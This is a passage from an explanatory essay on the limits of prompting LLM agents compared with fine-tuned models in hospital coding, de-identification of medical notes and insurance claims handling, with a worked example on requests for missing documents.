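A hospital that changes its definition of sepsis may have to relabel its records and retrain its model, whereas a company can change an agent's instructions in a few minutes. But the agent may not follow them every time, and written instructions do not always make up for a lack of training.

*Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* tested GPT-5 and models trained for the task on assigning billing codes to radiology reports. GPT-5 had an F1 of 11% without examples and 58% with a few in the prompt, while the trained models reached 70%. The examples closed about four fifths of the gap without retraining, but the remaining difference could be costly for a hospital that processes thousands of bills.

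Instructions written for one site can also fit the cases used to test them too closely. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) used a language model to find personal information in medical notes so that it could be removed. The researchers wrote extra instructions to correct the model's errors on 100 notes from one institution, then measured the improvement on the same notes. This is like scoring a predictive model on its training cases. Writing the instructions with half the notes and testing them on the other half would have been fairer, but only a test at other institutions could show whether the instructions help there.

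An agent can also ask for missing information. Google's eye-screening software could only reject a poor photograph, whereas an agent could ask the nurse for another while the patient was still in the room. But an agent may not ask, and the chatbots in the British study often did not get the details they were missing.

Suppose 200 of an insurer's 1,000 claims lack a document. If the agent declines all of them, staff have 200 claims to sort out. If it asks for the document and 70% of customers send it, staff have only 60. But if it also asks for documents on 10% of the 800 complete claims, it bothers 80 customers needlessly. The insurer could count the requests in a silent trial, but it would have to let the agent contact customers to find out how many reply.
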